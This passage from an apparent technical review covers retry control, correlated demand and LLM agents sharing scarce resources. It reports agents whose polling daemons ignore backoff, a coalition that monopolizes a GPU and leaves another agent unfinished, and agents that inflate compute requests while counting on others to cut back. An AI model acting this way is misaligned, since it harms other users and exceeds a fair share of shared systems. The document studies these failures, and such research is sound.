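To end an overload while new tasks keep arriving at a steady rate, senders have to send fewer retries, not just delay them. In the example, allowing two attempts instead of three would still leave the server overloaded, with about 1,160 requests a second. A retry budget works better because it caps retries at a set fraction of new tasks. With a 10 percent budget, senders can add at most 70 retries a second to the 700 new tasks, for a total of 770 requests. The server then clears its queue, and the failures and retries stop. With these numbers, any budget below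 about 43 percent would work.

A circuit breaker goes further and stops all requests to a failing service for a set time. The server can then clear its queue, but new tasks from users may pile up elsewhere. If the breaker in the example stays open for 30 seconds, 21,000 new tasks accumulate. The server can handle only 300 extra requests a second, so it needs at least 70 seconds to catch up. If senders released the whole backlog at once, they would overload the server again.

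Mehan and Saluja compared these methods in a simulation of five services in a chain, each running at half its capacity before the faults began. In the worst scenario, three of the services failed 60 percent of their requests. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded in that scenario and in a milder one, where one service failed half its requests.

| Retry rule | One service failing | Three services failing |
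|---|---|---|
| No retries | 71.7% | 55.4% |
| Three retries with backoff and jitter | 61.0% | 41.5% |
| Adaptive retry budget | 70.8% | 54.9% |

The budget started at 20 percent of normal load and halved each second while more than 30 percent of requests were failing or a service was reporting overload. It recovered gradually once failures became rare. A circuit breaker that opened for 30 seconds when the failure rate reached 50 percent also kept the extra load close to zero.

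Surprisingly, the middle row shows that retrying did more harm than not retrying, even with backoff and jitter. This agrees with the limit of backoff under a steady stream. The load rose only modestly, peaking at 1.34 times normal traffic in the simulation, whereas their formula allowed up to 10.3 times in the worst scenario. The peak was lower largely because full queues turned requests away. The budget avoided most of the damage but did slightly worse than no retries. It should help more with brief, isolated faults, where a second attempt usually succeeds, but none of these scenarios included such faults.

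### Raising slowly and halving

Backoff determines what a sender does after a failure, but not how fast it should send when nothing is failing. Jacobson's remedy for the internet also covered that. A sender raises its rate by a small fixed amount while its packets arrive and halves the rate when one is lost, a method called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. In 1989, Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed why this method leads senders toward equal shares without communicating with each other.

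Suppose two senders share a line that can carry 100 requests a second, with one sending 80 and the other 20. Whenever the total reaches 100, both receive an overload signal and halve their rates.

| Step | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line full | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Both add 25 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 | 15 |
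| Both add 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 100 | 15 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Both add 25 | 53.75 | 46.25 | 100 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. After ten rounds, the difference is less than 0.1. Other combinations don't even out the rates. If both senders cut their rates by a fixed amount instead of halving them, the difference would stay at 60. If both raised and lowered their rates by percentages, A would always send four times as much as B.

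The rule leaves some capacity idle, since the total swings between 50 and 100 and averages 75. Smaller cuts would leave less idle but take longer to even out the shares. *HiveMind* applies the rule to coding agents, adding half a call at each increase and halving after each error.

Polling agents with equal request rates would have equal chances at a free slot, at least if the slot goes to whoever asks first. But raising the rate until something fails makes sense only when sending requests faster gets more work done. A poll does no work itself, so a polling agent should stop speeding up once it polls often enough to notice a free slot soon enough for its task.

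### When an agent doesn't back off

These rules work only if senders follow them. If A in the example holds its rate at 80, B swings between 10 and 20. If A goes up to 100, the line is always full and B keeps halving its rate until it sends almost nothing. In a first-come queue, an agent gains even more by ignoring the rules, and the gain grows as the others back off. Suppose one of ten agents polls 30 times a second. If the other nine poll once a second, it wins 77 percent of the slots. If they have backed off to one request every 30 seconds, it sends 30 of the 30.3 requests that arrive each second and wins 99 percent.

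The internet has kept working despite this weakness partly because operating systems contain the sending rules, and few application developers replace them. But an agent chooses a sending rule every time it writes a polling daemon, perhaps without thinking about it.

A server that refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit can attach a Retry-After header, which gives the delay before retrying in seconds or as a date. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, recommends that servers send this guidance where they can. Clients that don't receive it must use a cautious rule, such as exponential backoff with jitter, and should poll less often. The guidance is useful because one error code can stand for very different situations. According to Joshi, a client should wait seconds if the service is overloaded, about a minute if it has hit a short-term rate limit,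 and until the provider's stated reset time if it has used up its usage allowance.

Some of the software beneath agents ignores the header. Klymenko set up a mock provider that refused requests with a header specifying a three-second wait. Spring AI waited, but LangChain4j, in its ordinary non-streaming mode, retried after about half a second. When Klymenko put a single retry layer beneath both libraries, all 36 of its waits lasted three seconds to within a hundredth of a second.

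No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether models obey a request to wait when they are able to. The closest, *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026), gave five OpenAI models a rate-limit error in the middle of a task. When the message ended "Wait before retrying.", the models gave up in 89 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the model. When it told them to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat, they completed the task in 88 percent of trials on average. However, the models had no clock or terminal, and a repeated call succeeded at once, so the experiment measured whether they called again, not whether they waited.

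When another of Xu and Wu's messages reported only that the operation had failed, the models recovered in 59 percent of trials. They recovered in 5 percent when the message gave the rate limit as the cause but included no advice. These agents stopped too readily, the opposite of what happened in Anthropic's queue. This may be because Anthropic's agents could set up a background program to keep asking, which an agent with only a fixed set of tools can't do. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

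*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) examines what models do when a call times out and they can't tell whether it took effect. Two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4, chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the retry option was listed first. If the order of a list can change decisions that much, a sentence asking an agent to back off is a weak safeguard. A retry layer like Klymenko's doesn't depend on the model's decision, but it controls only the requests that pass through it, and a daemon written by the agent can send requests straight to the server.

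## Agents that reason alike and ask at the same moment

Demand that a server can handle on average still varies from minute to minute, and it varies more when the agents tend to make the same choice. Jitter spreads out retries after a collision, but agents that reason alike can also collide on their first request.

### How correlation widens the swings in demand

Suppose N agents each decide once a minute whether to send a request, and each does so with probability p. Average demand is Np. One agent's choice has a variance of p(1 − p), and if the agents choose independently, demand has a variance of Np(1 − p). If they don't, each agent's choice also varies together with the choices of the other N − 1. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents, which is 0 when their choices are unrelated and 1 when they always match. Then

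variance of demand = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* derives this formula to explain how similar reasoning could overload a shared resource.

Suppose 100 agents share a server that can accept 60 requests a minute, and each agent has a 50 percent chance of sending a request in any given minute. Average demand is 50 requests a minute. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is 5, and demand exceeds 60 in about 2 percent of minutes. If ρ, the correlation between any two agents' choices, is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 23, and demand exceeds 60 in about a third of minutes. The server refuses the excess in those minutes, even though it has spare capacity in others, so it accepts an average of about 45 requests a minute instead of 50.

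The figure of a third is based on the assumption that demand spreads smoothly around its average. If the agents instead chose independently in 80 percent of minutes and all followed a single coin toss in the other 20 percent, the correlation would still be 0.2, but demand would exceed 60 in only about 11 percent of minutes. In most of those minutes, all 100 agents would ask at once.

Adding users doesn't smooth out correlated demand. With 10,000 independent agents and capacity for 6,000 requests a minute, the standard deviation of demand is 50 requests, and the server would practically never overload. With ρ at 0.2, the standard deviation is about 2,240, and the server still overloads in about a third of minutes.

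### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the underlying problem in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. *Shedding light on El Farol* recounts his version, in which 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too crowded. A prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if all 100 expect a quiet night, all 100 go.

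Arthur therefore gave each customer several rules for predicting attendance from recent weeks, and each customer followed whichever rule had predicted best. According to *Econophysics* (2009), a review of such models, attendance then fluctuated around the limit, apparently at random. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that when the bar has room for exactly half the customers, the problem becomes the minority game, in which whoever makes the less popular choice wins.

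Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang formalized the minority game in 1997. Later research, summarized in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, shows that simple players with varied, uncorrelated rules can keep attendance at a bar near capacity with nobody in charge, while players with similar rules swing between crowding the bar and leaving it empty. This supports the intuition that a varied group of agents is safer than a uniform one.

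### How alike AI agents are

In its August experiments, Anthropic found several cases of agents making the same choices. In an early version of its game-building test, agents running on the same model all started at once, and 18 of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following light, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to one another and divided up the ideas.

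Agents can share a preference without their choices being correlated, however. If each agent had independently had a 60 percent chance of choosing "mvp-game-loop", the expected number would be 18 of 30, with ρ at zero. Such a preference keeps demand for one thing constantly high. For ρ to be above zero, the agents' choices have to change together. The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma are closer to that, and they sharply reduced the agents' total reward, although Anthropic doesn't say how many games it ran.

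Making agents choose at different times, or choose differently, makes their requests less correlated, but it can't help if average demand is already above capacity. The polling daemons in Anthropic's job queue sent requests continuously, so their demand was probably constantly high.

Anthropic expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compared the two in a commuting game. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4-mini each chose one of two identical roads every day, and a road became slower as more of them used it. The average trip would take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 60.8 minutes if each tossed a coin.

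When the agents knew only their own recent trips, almost all of them switched roads every day. In one run, a random split of the 50 agents, 21 to 29, became 2 to 48 within two days, and the crowd kept moving back and forth. The average trip across the runs took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded reduced the average to 64 minutes. After Ezaki and colleagues added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96 percent of the agents ended up on the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. When 47 agents were on one road, any agent on it could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few did.

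In groups of 20 people, the average trip took about 62 minutes, both with the warning and with a plain report of travel times. In groups of 20 GPT agents, it took 96 minutes with the warning and 73 with the plain report. Some people regularly took the less crowded road and others regularly avoided it, while the agents differed little in their habits. The comparison isn't controlled, because the people played at a different time and could earn a bonus for short trips. The warning also had less effect on other models, adding only about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about five with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

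### Three or four agents and a limited resource

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* applied El Farol to AI agents. Groups of three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, every agent decided whether to request a place. An agent gained a point for requesting when the resource had room or for holding back when it was overloaded, and otherwise lost a point. The agents knew the group size and capacity and saw attendance for the previous five to ten rounds, but they couldn't communicate. Many had a personality written into their instructions, such as "risk-averse" or "optimist". There were 43 runs with 154 agents in total.

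The study compared the agents with a simple random rule. If N agents share C places and each asks with probability

p = C/N

then average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two places, each asks half the time, and three or more ask in 31.25 percent of rounds. The smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds. The larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5 percent.

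The random rule is a modest standard because it matches demand to capacity only on average. With 100 agents and 50 places, it overloads the resource in 46 percent of rounds, though usually by only a few requests. If each agent asked with probability 0.4 instead, overloads would fall below 2 percent of rounds, but an average of ten places would be empty.

The random rule also does not follow from the agents' instructions, which told them to maximize their own score. With four agents and two places, an agent that asks wins if at most one other agent asks, and an agent that holds back wins if all three others ask. Self-interested players who chose independently would each settle on asking about 65 percent of the time, which makes the two chances of winning equal, and they would overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. By this calculation, the smaller models did about as well as such players,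 and only the larger models did worse.

The comparison between model sizes is uncertain too, as the paper acknowledges. The runs also differed in group size, capacity, personalities and the method of adding randomness, which may explain part of the difference of almost 19 percentage points. The paper gives no margins of error for the two percentages.

A clustering algorithm sorted the 154 agents into three types by how they behaved.

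| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked | Requests that succeeded | Longest wait for a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 73.5 rounds |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 13.1% | 35.0 rounds |

The names are confusing, since the "Opportunistic" agents asked most often. Three of them asked in every round and never got a place. The types, which the paper calls tribes, are categories that the algorithm found afterward, not alliances. They partly reflect the agents' instructions. About three-quarters of the optimists and of the agents told to follow trends were classed as Opportunistic, and 58 percent of the risk-averse ones were classed as Conservative. No type behaved like the random rule, under which agents ask at a rate near C/N and regularly get places.

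The paper's overload figure for larger models and its figures for agent types can't all be right unless they come from different runs. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to ask. If 72.5 percent of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have asked during an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet the paper classes 19 of the 20 agents in its large-model runs with groups of four as Aggressive, and agents of that type asked during an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average.

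The paper attributes the overloads to correlated reasoning, but its data offer little support for that. In one set of runs, three agents with the same personality competed for a single place. Risk-averse groups overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, trend followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent. The paper estimated that each group was equivalent to between 2.88 and 2.98 independent agents, compared with 2.80 for a control group that tossed coins. The agents' choices were therefore no more correlated than the coin tosses. High average demand is enough to explain the overloads, since three agents that each independently asked 80 percent of the time would overload a single place in 90 percent of rounds.

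### Changing the correlation while demand stays the same

Testing the effect of correlation requires holding average demand fixed. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, came close to this with two simulated servers. In the key test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. All nine agents learned that A, which had been down, had just completed a job. They could finish eight jobs if they split up well, but only six if they all chose A. If each agent chose independently with the same probability of picking A, they could expect to finish at most 7.4 jobs on average.

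The prompts also contained a number, with no instruction to use it. In some groups, all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often. GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost the same share of its jobs to A either way, 160 of 216 with common numbers and 158 with different ones. But its groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers, so correlation alone reduced the jobs completed by 29 percent. With a common number, 17 of the 24 groups sent everything to A, and the other seven sent most of their jobs to B, which could take only two. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's groups averaged 5.50 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers.

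Giving agents different numbers didn't help every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever number it received, and GPT-6 Luna chose A almost every time. Telling Haiku that nine agents were competing made no difference.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) examines how an irrelevant number can synchronize agents. Without communicating, groups of four agents had to get as close as possible to having one-third of their members take part in an activity. Each prompt included a long identifier, like those software assigns to records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they treated the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had a different random identifier, this worked about as well as tossing a weighted coin.

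When all four agents had the same identifier, the average participation rate didn't change, but the agents were unanimous in 91 percent of Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's. Independent choices would have produced unanimity in about a fifth of groups. The group's error, measured as the squared distance from one-third, was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would give, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between agents' choices by the variance formula. Agents handling the same ticket or job record could easily receive the same identifier.

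Identifiers that begin with their creation time raised average demand instead. Those created at the same moment start with the same digits, which currently put them near the bottom of the range. Even when each agent had its own identifier of this kind, more than 90 percent took part, almost three times the target.

Instructions reduced the correlation but didn't eliminate it. When the prompt told each agent to take part with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others, groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous in 61 percent of cases for Sol and 69 percent for Gemini. Combining models from different companies might not help much, though Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups. In a separate test on the same identifiers, Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 percent of the time, against 53 percent expected by chance.

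### Whether varied models are safer

Unlike the minority-game research, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that varied models can make overloads more common. Johnson had seven agents compete for between one and six places over 500 rounds, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Besides the number of places, he varied whether the agents ran on different models, whether they learned from their results, and whether they formed groups.

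The agents ran on very small language models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model was given only a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next number. A program converted the prediction into the chance that the next round's demand would fit within capacity. Each agent had a disposition, a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly it followed or went against its model's prediction. A weighted coin toss then decided whether the agent asked. In the versions with learning, dispositions changed according to results.

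| Population | Different models | Learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses at C/N | No | No | No |
| Identical models that learn | No | Yes | No |
| Different models | Yes | No | No |
| Different models that learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different models that learn and form groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, agents that decided by coin toss overloaded it least often, and identical models that learned overloaded it most often. This order reversed at about half, and did so with 11 and 15 agents too. When there was room for more than about 60 percent of the agents, different models that learned caused almost no overloads, with or without groups.

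Johnson traces the reversal to opposing blocs. Learning pushed some agents to follow their predictions and others to oppose them, and the grouped agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three with one agent left over. If the blocs take turns, three or four agents ask in each round, which is too many for two places but not for five. The table below illustrates this with seven agents. Its figures are calculations for simplified cases, not Johnson's results. In every row except the first, each agent asks half the time.

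| How the seven agents choose | Rounds overloaded with 2 places | Rounds overloaded with 5 places |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with probability C/N | 32% | 36% |
| Independently, half the time | 77% | 6% |
| Two blocs of three taking turns, one agent alone | 100% | 0% |
| All seven together | 50% | 50% |

The coin-tossing agents do best with two places because the rule that sets their odds includes the capacity. The other agents never learn the capacity, so they can't lower their requests to match it. With five places, the same rule makes the coin-tossing agents ask more often, and they overload the resource about as often as before. Agents that keep asking half the time avoid most overloads with five places, but they use only three or four of the places. Johnson's measure counts overloads but not empty places, so it makes the more complex groups look better when places are plentiful.

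Group formation limited how many agents could move together. With 15 agents, it reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were places for 40 percent of them, but increased overloads by 8.9 points when there were places for 67 percent. Johnson attributes the reduction to blocs limiting the variance of demand, which depends on the sum of the squares of their sizes. Two blocs of three and a single agent give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, while a herd of seven gives 49. But lower variance prevents overloads only if average demand is near or below capacity. In the table, with two places, a herd of seven overloads the resource less often than seven independent agents, because sometimes none of the herd asks. High variance alone therefore can't explain why the identical models that learned did worst, and presumably they also asked too often.

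These results don't show that a uniform group is safer. Johnson suggests that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should all run the same cheap software, but his best result was calculated for a group that decides by coin tosses with the right odds, without language models. Among the agents that learned, groups of different models did better than groups of identical ones when places were scarce. Variety helps keep agents from all asking at once, but if the average number of requests is too high, they also have to make fewer requests.

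A few agents scored very well when places were scarcest, but the scoring overstates their success. When the resource had only one place, agents in groups that followed their predictions won 84 percent of rounds, even though the resource was overloaded in 92 percent of rounds. Holding back during an overload counted as a win, so these agents won mostly by staying away rather than by getting the place.

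### From small games to current agents

Johnson's agents have little in common with an agent that reads files and runs commands. They never received a goal or reasoned in words, and code formed their groups. Johnson argues that small models suit devices such as cars and medical monitors, which may have to decide without a connection to a larger system. For larger models, he relies on the comparison in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, which didn't control for the other differences between its runs.

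Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found no such trend with size. They had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating, and told each copy that it was playing against the same model. When two players had to choose different actions, several small models did almost as badly as possible. The two most capable models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did well in this game and in most of the other two-player games. Because of the cost, they weren't tested in the games with four to six players, so the study doesn't show whether they would also do well in larger groups.

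In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to server A after learning that it had recovered, and left server B idle. Sol and Opus were using a medium level of reasoning. Concentrating on one server didn't always reduce the number of jobs finished. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had a second chance to submit, Haiku and Luna finished as many jobs as the servers could handle.

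Small changes to what agents see can also determine whether they synchronize. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, ran a game in which agents moved around a circle and saw the other agents' positions as either numerical summaries or histograms. GPT agents synchronized when given summaries but not when given histograms. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern when the game tied the agents together more strongly. A correlation measured among agents reading one status page may therefore not apply to agents reading another.

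Agents that can talk to each other may behave differently. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents that could send messages formed social groups, and attendance stayed slightly above the bar's limit. Most of the other experiments gave each agent a short menu of choices and no tools. Agents doing real work will have different tasks and histories, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did.

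An operator could estimate the correlation from a server's logs. If N agents each ask with probability p in a given minute, rearranging the variance formula gives

ρ = (variance of demand ÷ (Np(1 − p)) − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

If 100 agents each ask half the time, a standard deviation of 10 requests instead of 5 would mean ρ is about 0.03. But agents may also ask together because their users all start work at 9 a.m., so the operator would have to compare minutes from the same time of day before attributing the correlation to similar reasoning.

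## Agents that ask for more capacity than the group can sustain

An agent can help overload a server with a single large request. Over-requesting means asking for a larger share of a resource than the group could sustain if every member did the same. An agent can over-request even when it has a good use for everything it asks for and the server could supply it if the others asked for little.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines and tests two separate problems, over-requesting and monopolization. By its definitions, over-requesting occurs when total demand exceeds capacity and the group's performance falls below a failure threshold, even though some division of the capacity would have let the group succeed. Monopolization occurs when a coalition of agents uses nearly all the capacity over some period while at least one other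 agent gets less than the minimum its task needs. Total use can stay within capacity during a monopoly, so an operator who measures only total use may not notice it.

### A monopoly that finished more jobs

In the monopolization experiment, three agents (A, B and C) shared one GPU. Each had the same job, with a first stage of 6 hours and a second of 4 hours. The first 20 hours on the GPU cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. A stage had to fit within one price period. The agents queued in the order A, B, C and went to the back after each stage, but an agent that had just finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move one of the others to the front.

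In four of six trials, A used its guarantee after its first stage, always for C rather than B, which was already next in line. In several logs, A described this as creating an ally, and C often used its own guarantee for A in return. When guarantees were free, the GPU tended to run stages for A, C, A and C, in that order. Those stages took 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, the entire cheap period. A and C finished their jobs, but B didn't because it couldn't afford the higher price.

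The alliance's monopoly was unfair to B, but under the experiment's rules it got as much work done as the cheap hours allowed. If nobody had used a guarantee, the three first stages would have taken 18 of the 20 hours. No second stage would have fitted into the remaining two, and at the higher price a second stage cost $600, more than the $500 each agent had. All three jobs would have stayed unfinished, whereas the alliance finished two. When each guarantee cost $80, Huang and colleagues counted fewer monopolization failures, but A and C cooperated only until A was done, and only A finished its job.

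### Five services on one server

Over-requesting does reduce throughput in the experiment that Huang and colleagues designed to test it. Five agents provided image, text, video, code and voice services from one server with 20 teraflops of computing power (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total, X, was 20 or less, all five received what they had asked for. If X was higher, the server throttled everyone:

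compute received = compute requested × (20 ÷ X)²

Each agent's score for a round was the quality of its output, which rose with the compute it received. After each round, the agents got a report of the allocations and how much the throttle had reduced them. Messages went from the user to the five agents, then to a summary agent, so the five had no way to agree with each other on shares.

Because the rule squares the reduction, asking for too much lowers the total compute the agents receive. Above the threshold, the amounts received add up to 400 ÷ X, so a total request of 40 gives the agents 10 teraflops between them, half of what the server could have supplied. If all five services benefit equally from compute, and each extra unit helps less than the one before, the group does best when each agent asks for 4. The table shows how many teraflops one agent gets by asking for 4 or 8.

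| Its request | Request by each of the other four | It receives | Each of the others receives | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.56 | 2.78 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.23 | 2.47 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 |

If all five agents request 4 teraflops each and one then raises its request to 8, the total rises to 24. The throttle multiplies every request by (20 ÷ 24)², or about 0.69. The agent that asked for more gains 1.56 teraflops, while the other four lose a total of 4.89.

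Asking for 8 also gives an agent the most compute, whatever the others ask for. If the other four ask for S in total and the agent asks for x, a throttled server gives it 400x ÷ (x + S)², which rises with x as long as x is smaller than S. Since S is at least 8 and one agent can ask for at most 8, a larger request always brings more compute. But when all five ask for 8, each receives 2, half of what it would get if all asked for 4. The agents face the same prisoner's dilemma as in the polling race, except that they make larger requests instead of more frequent ones.

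The loss depends on the throttling rule. If the server had multiplied requests by 20 ÷ X without squaring it, each of five agents requesting 8 teraflops would have received 4. An agent would still have gained by inflating its request, but the server would have delivered all 20 teraflops. The squared rule is closer to a server that wastes capacity when overloaded, for example by spending time refusing requests.

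The agents' instructions gave them two goals, doing their own task well and avoiding the throttle, so they weren't simply maximizing their scores. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the instructions, which ranked task quality first, ranked avoiding the throttle first, or left the goals unranked. Throttling was worst when task quality came first, but it persisted in all three versions. Some agents never lowered their requests, which Huang and colleagues interpret as relying on the others to cut back.

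Huang and colleagues tested only one remedy, changing the instructions. They conclude that this reduces the problem but can't eliminate it, and suggest coordination mechanisms or hard limits instead. Such limits would have to cap the size of requests or divide the capacity in a way that doesn't reward inflated requests.

The evidence is limited. Each version ran three times, for 15 rounds in all. The published results give only average requests and the loss calculated from them, so they don't show how many rounds had demand above 20. For example, if the agents asked for a total of 16 in each of four rounds and 40 in the fifth, the average would be 20.8, which would look like slight overload in every round. The description of the experiment doesn't name the model, but other experiments in the paper used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released before 2026.

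### Programs that play for the models

Five agents is a small group for a shared service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis and colleagues, studies larger groups by having models write programs that play games for them. A model describes a strategy in words, then turns it into code that chooses between two actions each round based on what has happened so far. The model takes no further part, much as an agent that has written a polling daemon no longer decides on each poll. Developers can read the strategy before using it, but the program has no tools and can't rewrite itself if the strategy works badly.

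Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one, 9,216 in all. The prompts described the collective attitude as altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and the selfish one as individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. The players couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only how many of the others had cooperated.

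In the public-goods game, players keep a unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute, and those who don't contribute also keep their unit. The common-pool game most closely resembles over-requesting. Players draw on a stock that regrows, such as a forest, and each takes either a restrained amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the restrained amount, they use half of a full stock and it grows back completely, but if everyone takes twice as much, the stock runs out in one round and never recovers.

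The rules of the common-pool game give players a much stronger incentive to take more in a large group than in a small one. The table shows one player's total payoff over the game's 20 rounds, assuming that players never change their behavior. A restrained player earns 2 per round while the stock is full.

| Case | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player, if all show restraint | 40 | 40 |
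| One heavy user among restrained players | 46 | 79 |
| Each restrained player beside one heavy user | 23 | 39 |
| Each player, if all are heavy users | 4 | 4 |

A lone heavy user in a group of four depletes the stock it depends on and ends up only 15 percent ahead. In a group of 64, it barely affects the stock and almost doubles its payoff, while the other players lose hardly anything. Similarly, a contributor in the public-goods game gets back half of its unit in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64.

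### What the instructions changed and which models did better

To see how the instructions affected the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. They used each program's responses to these 5,461 histories to characterize its behavior. The attitude in the prompt had a large effect. In the common-pool game, GPT's programs cooperated 67 percent of the time with a collective prompt and 15 percent with a selfish one. The figures were 51 and 28 percent for Claude, and 33 and 12 percent for Gemini.

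In the common-pool game, all three models wrote programs for the word "collective" that were more similar to the selfish programs than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who asks for a "collective" strategy might therefore get one that takes more than the user expected.

In another analysis, Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish programs written by the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They sampled each mixture 200 times and measured welfare, the total payoff of all players, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible total) to 100 percent (the best).

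No model did best in every game. Gemini's programs kept welfare high in the public-goods game even when all of them were selfish, because they were more willing to cooperate at the start. Groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish programs did almost as badly as possible. In the collective-risk game, Claude's programs achieved high welfare when about 40 percent of them were collective, compared with about 45 percent for GPT and 50 percent for Gemini.

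The common-pool game showed that tests on small groups can be misleading. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four with any mix of attitudes. At 64, even a group of only its collective programs reached just 50 percent of the welfare scale. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well at every size, but groups with a selfish majority got worse as they grew.

### When users copy whatever pays

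The last analysis simulated how the mix of programs might change if people copied their more successful peers. Each of 512 simulated users had a model and an attitude, and received a program written by that model with that attitude. After playing, each user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random. The larger the other user's advantage, the more likely the first was to switch to the other's model and attitude. Willis and colleagues repeated this for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations.

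| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare was much lower in the larger groups in every game. Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users survive in small groups because some of these groups contain only collective users by chance. Those groups do well, so others copy them. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users, but a group of 64 practically never does. In mixed groups, selfish users earn more than the collective users beside them, so the selfish attitude spreads.

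Users could therefore turn a model toward selfish strategies even if its developer released it to cooperate by default. The simulation doesn't predict whether or how fast this would happen, because it leaves out the cost of switching and every reason other than payoff for choosing a model. The result was similar when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. Changing how strongly payoffs influenced copying changed the numbers, but the risk was still greater in larger groups.

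### Shared stocks since GovSim

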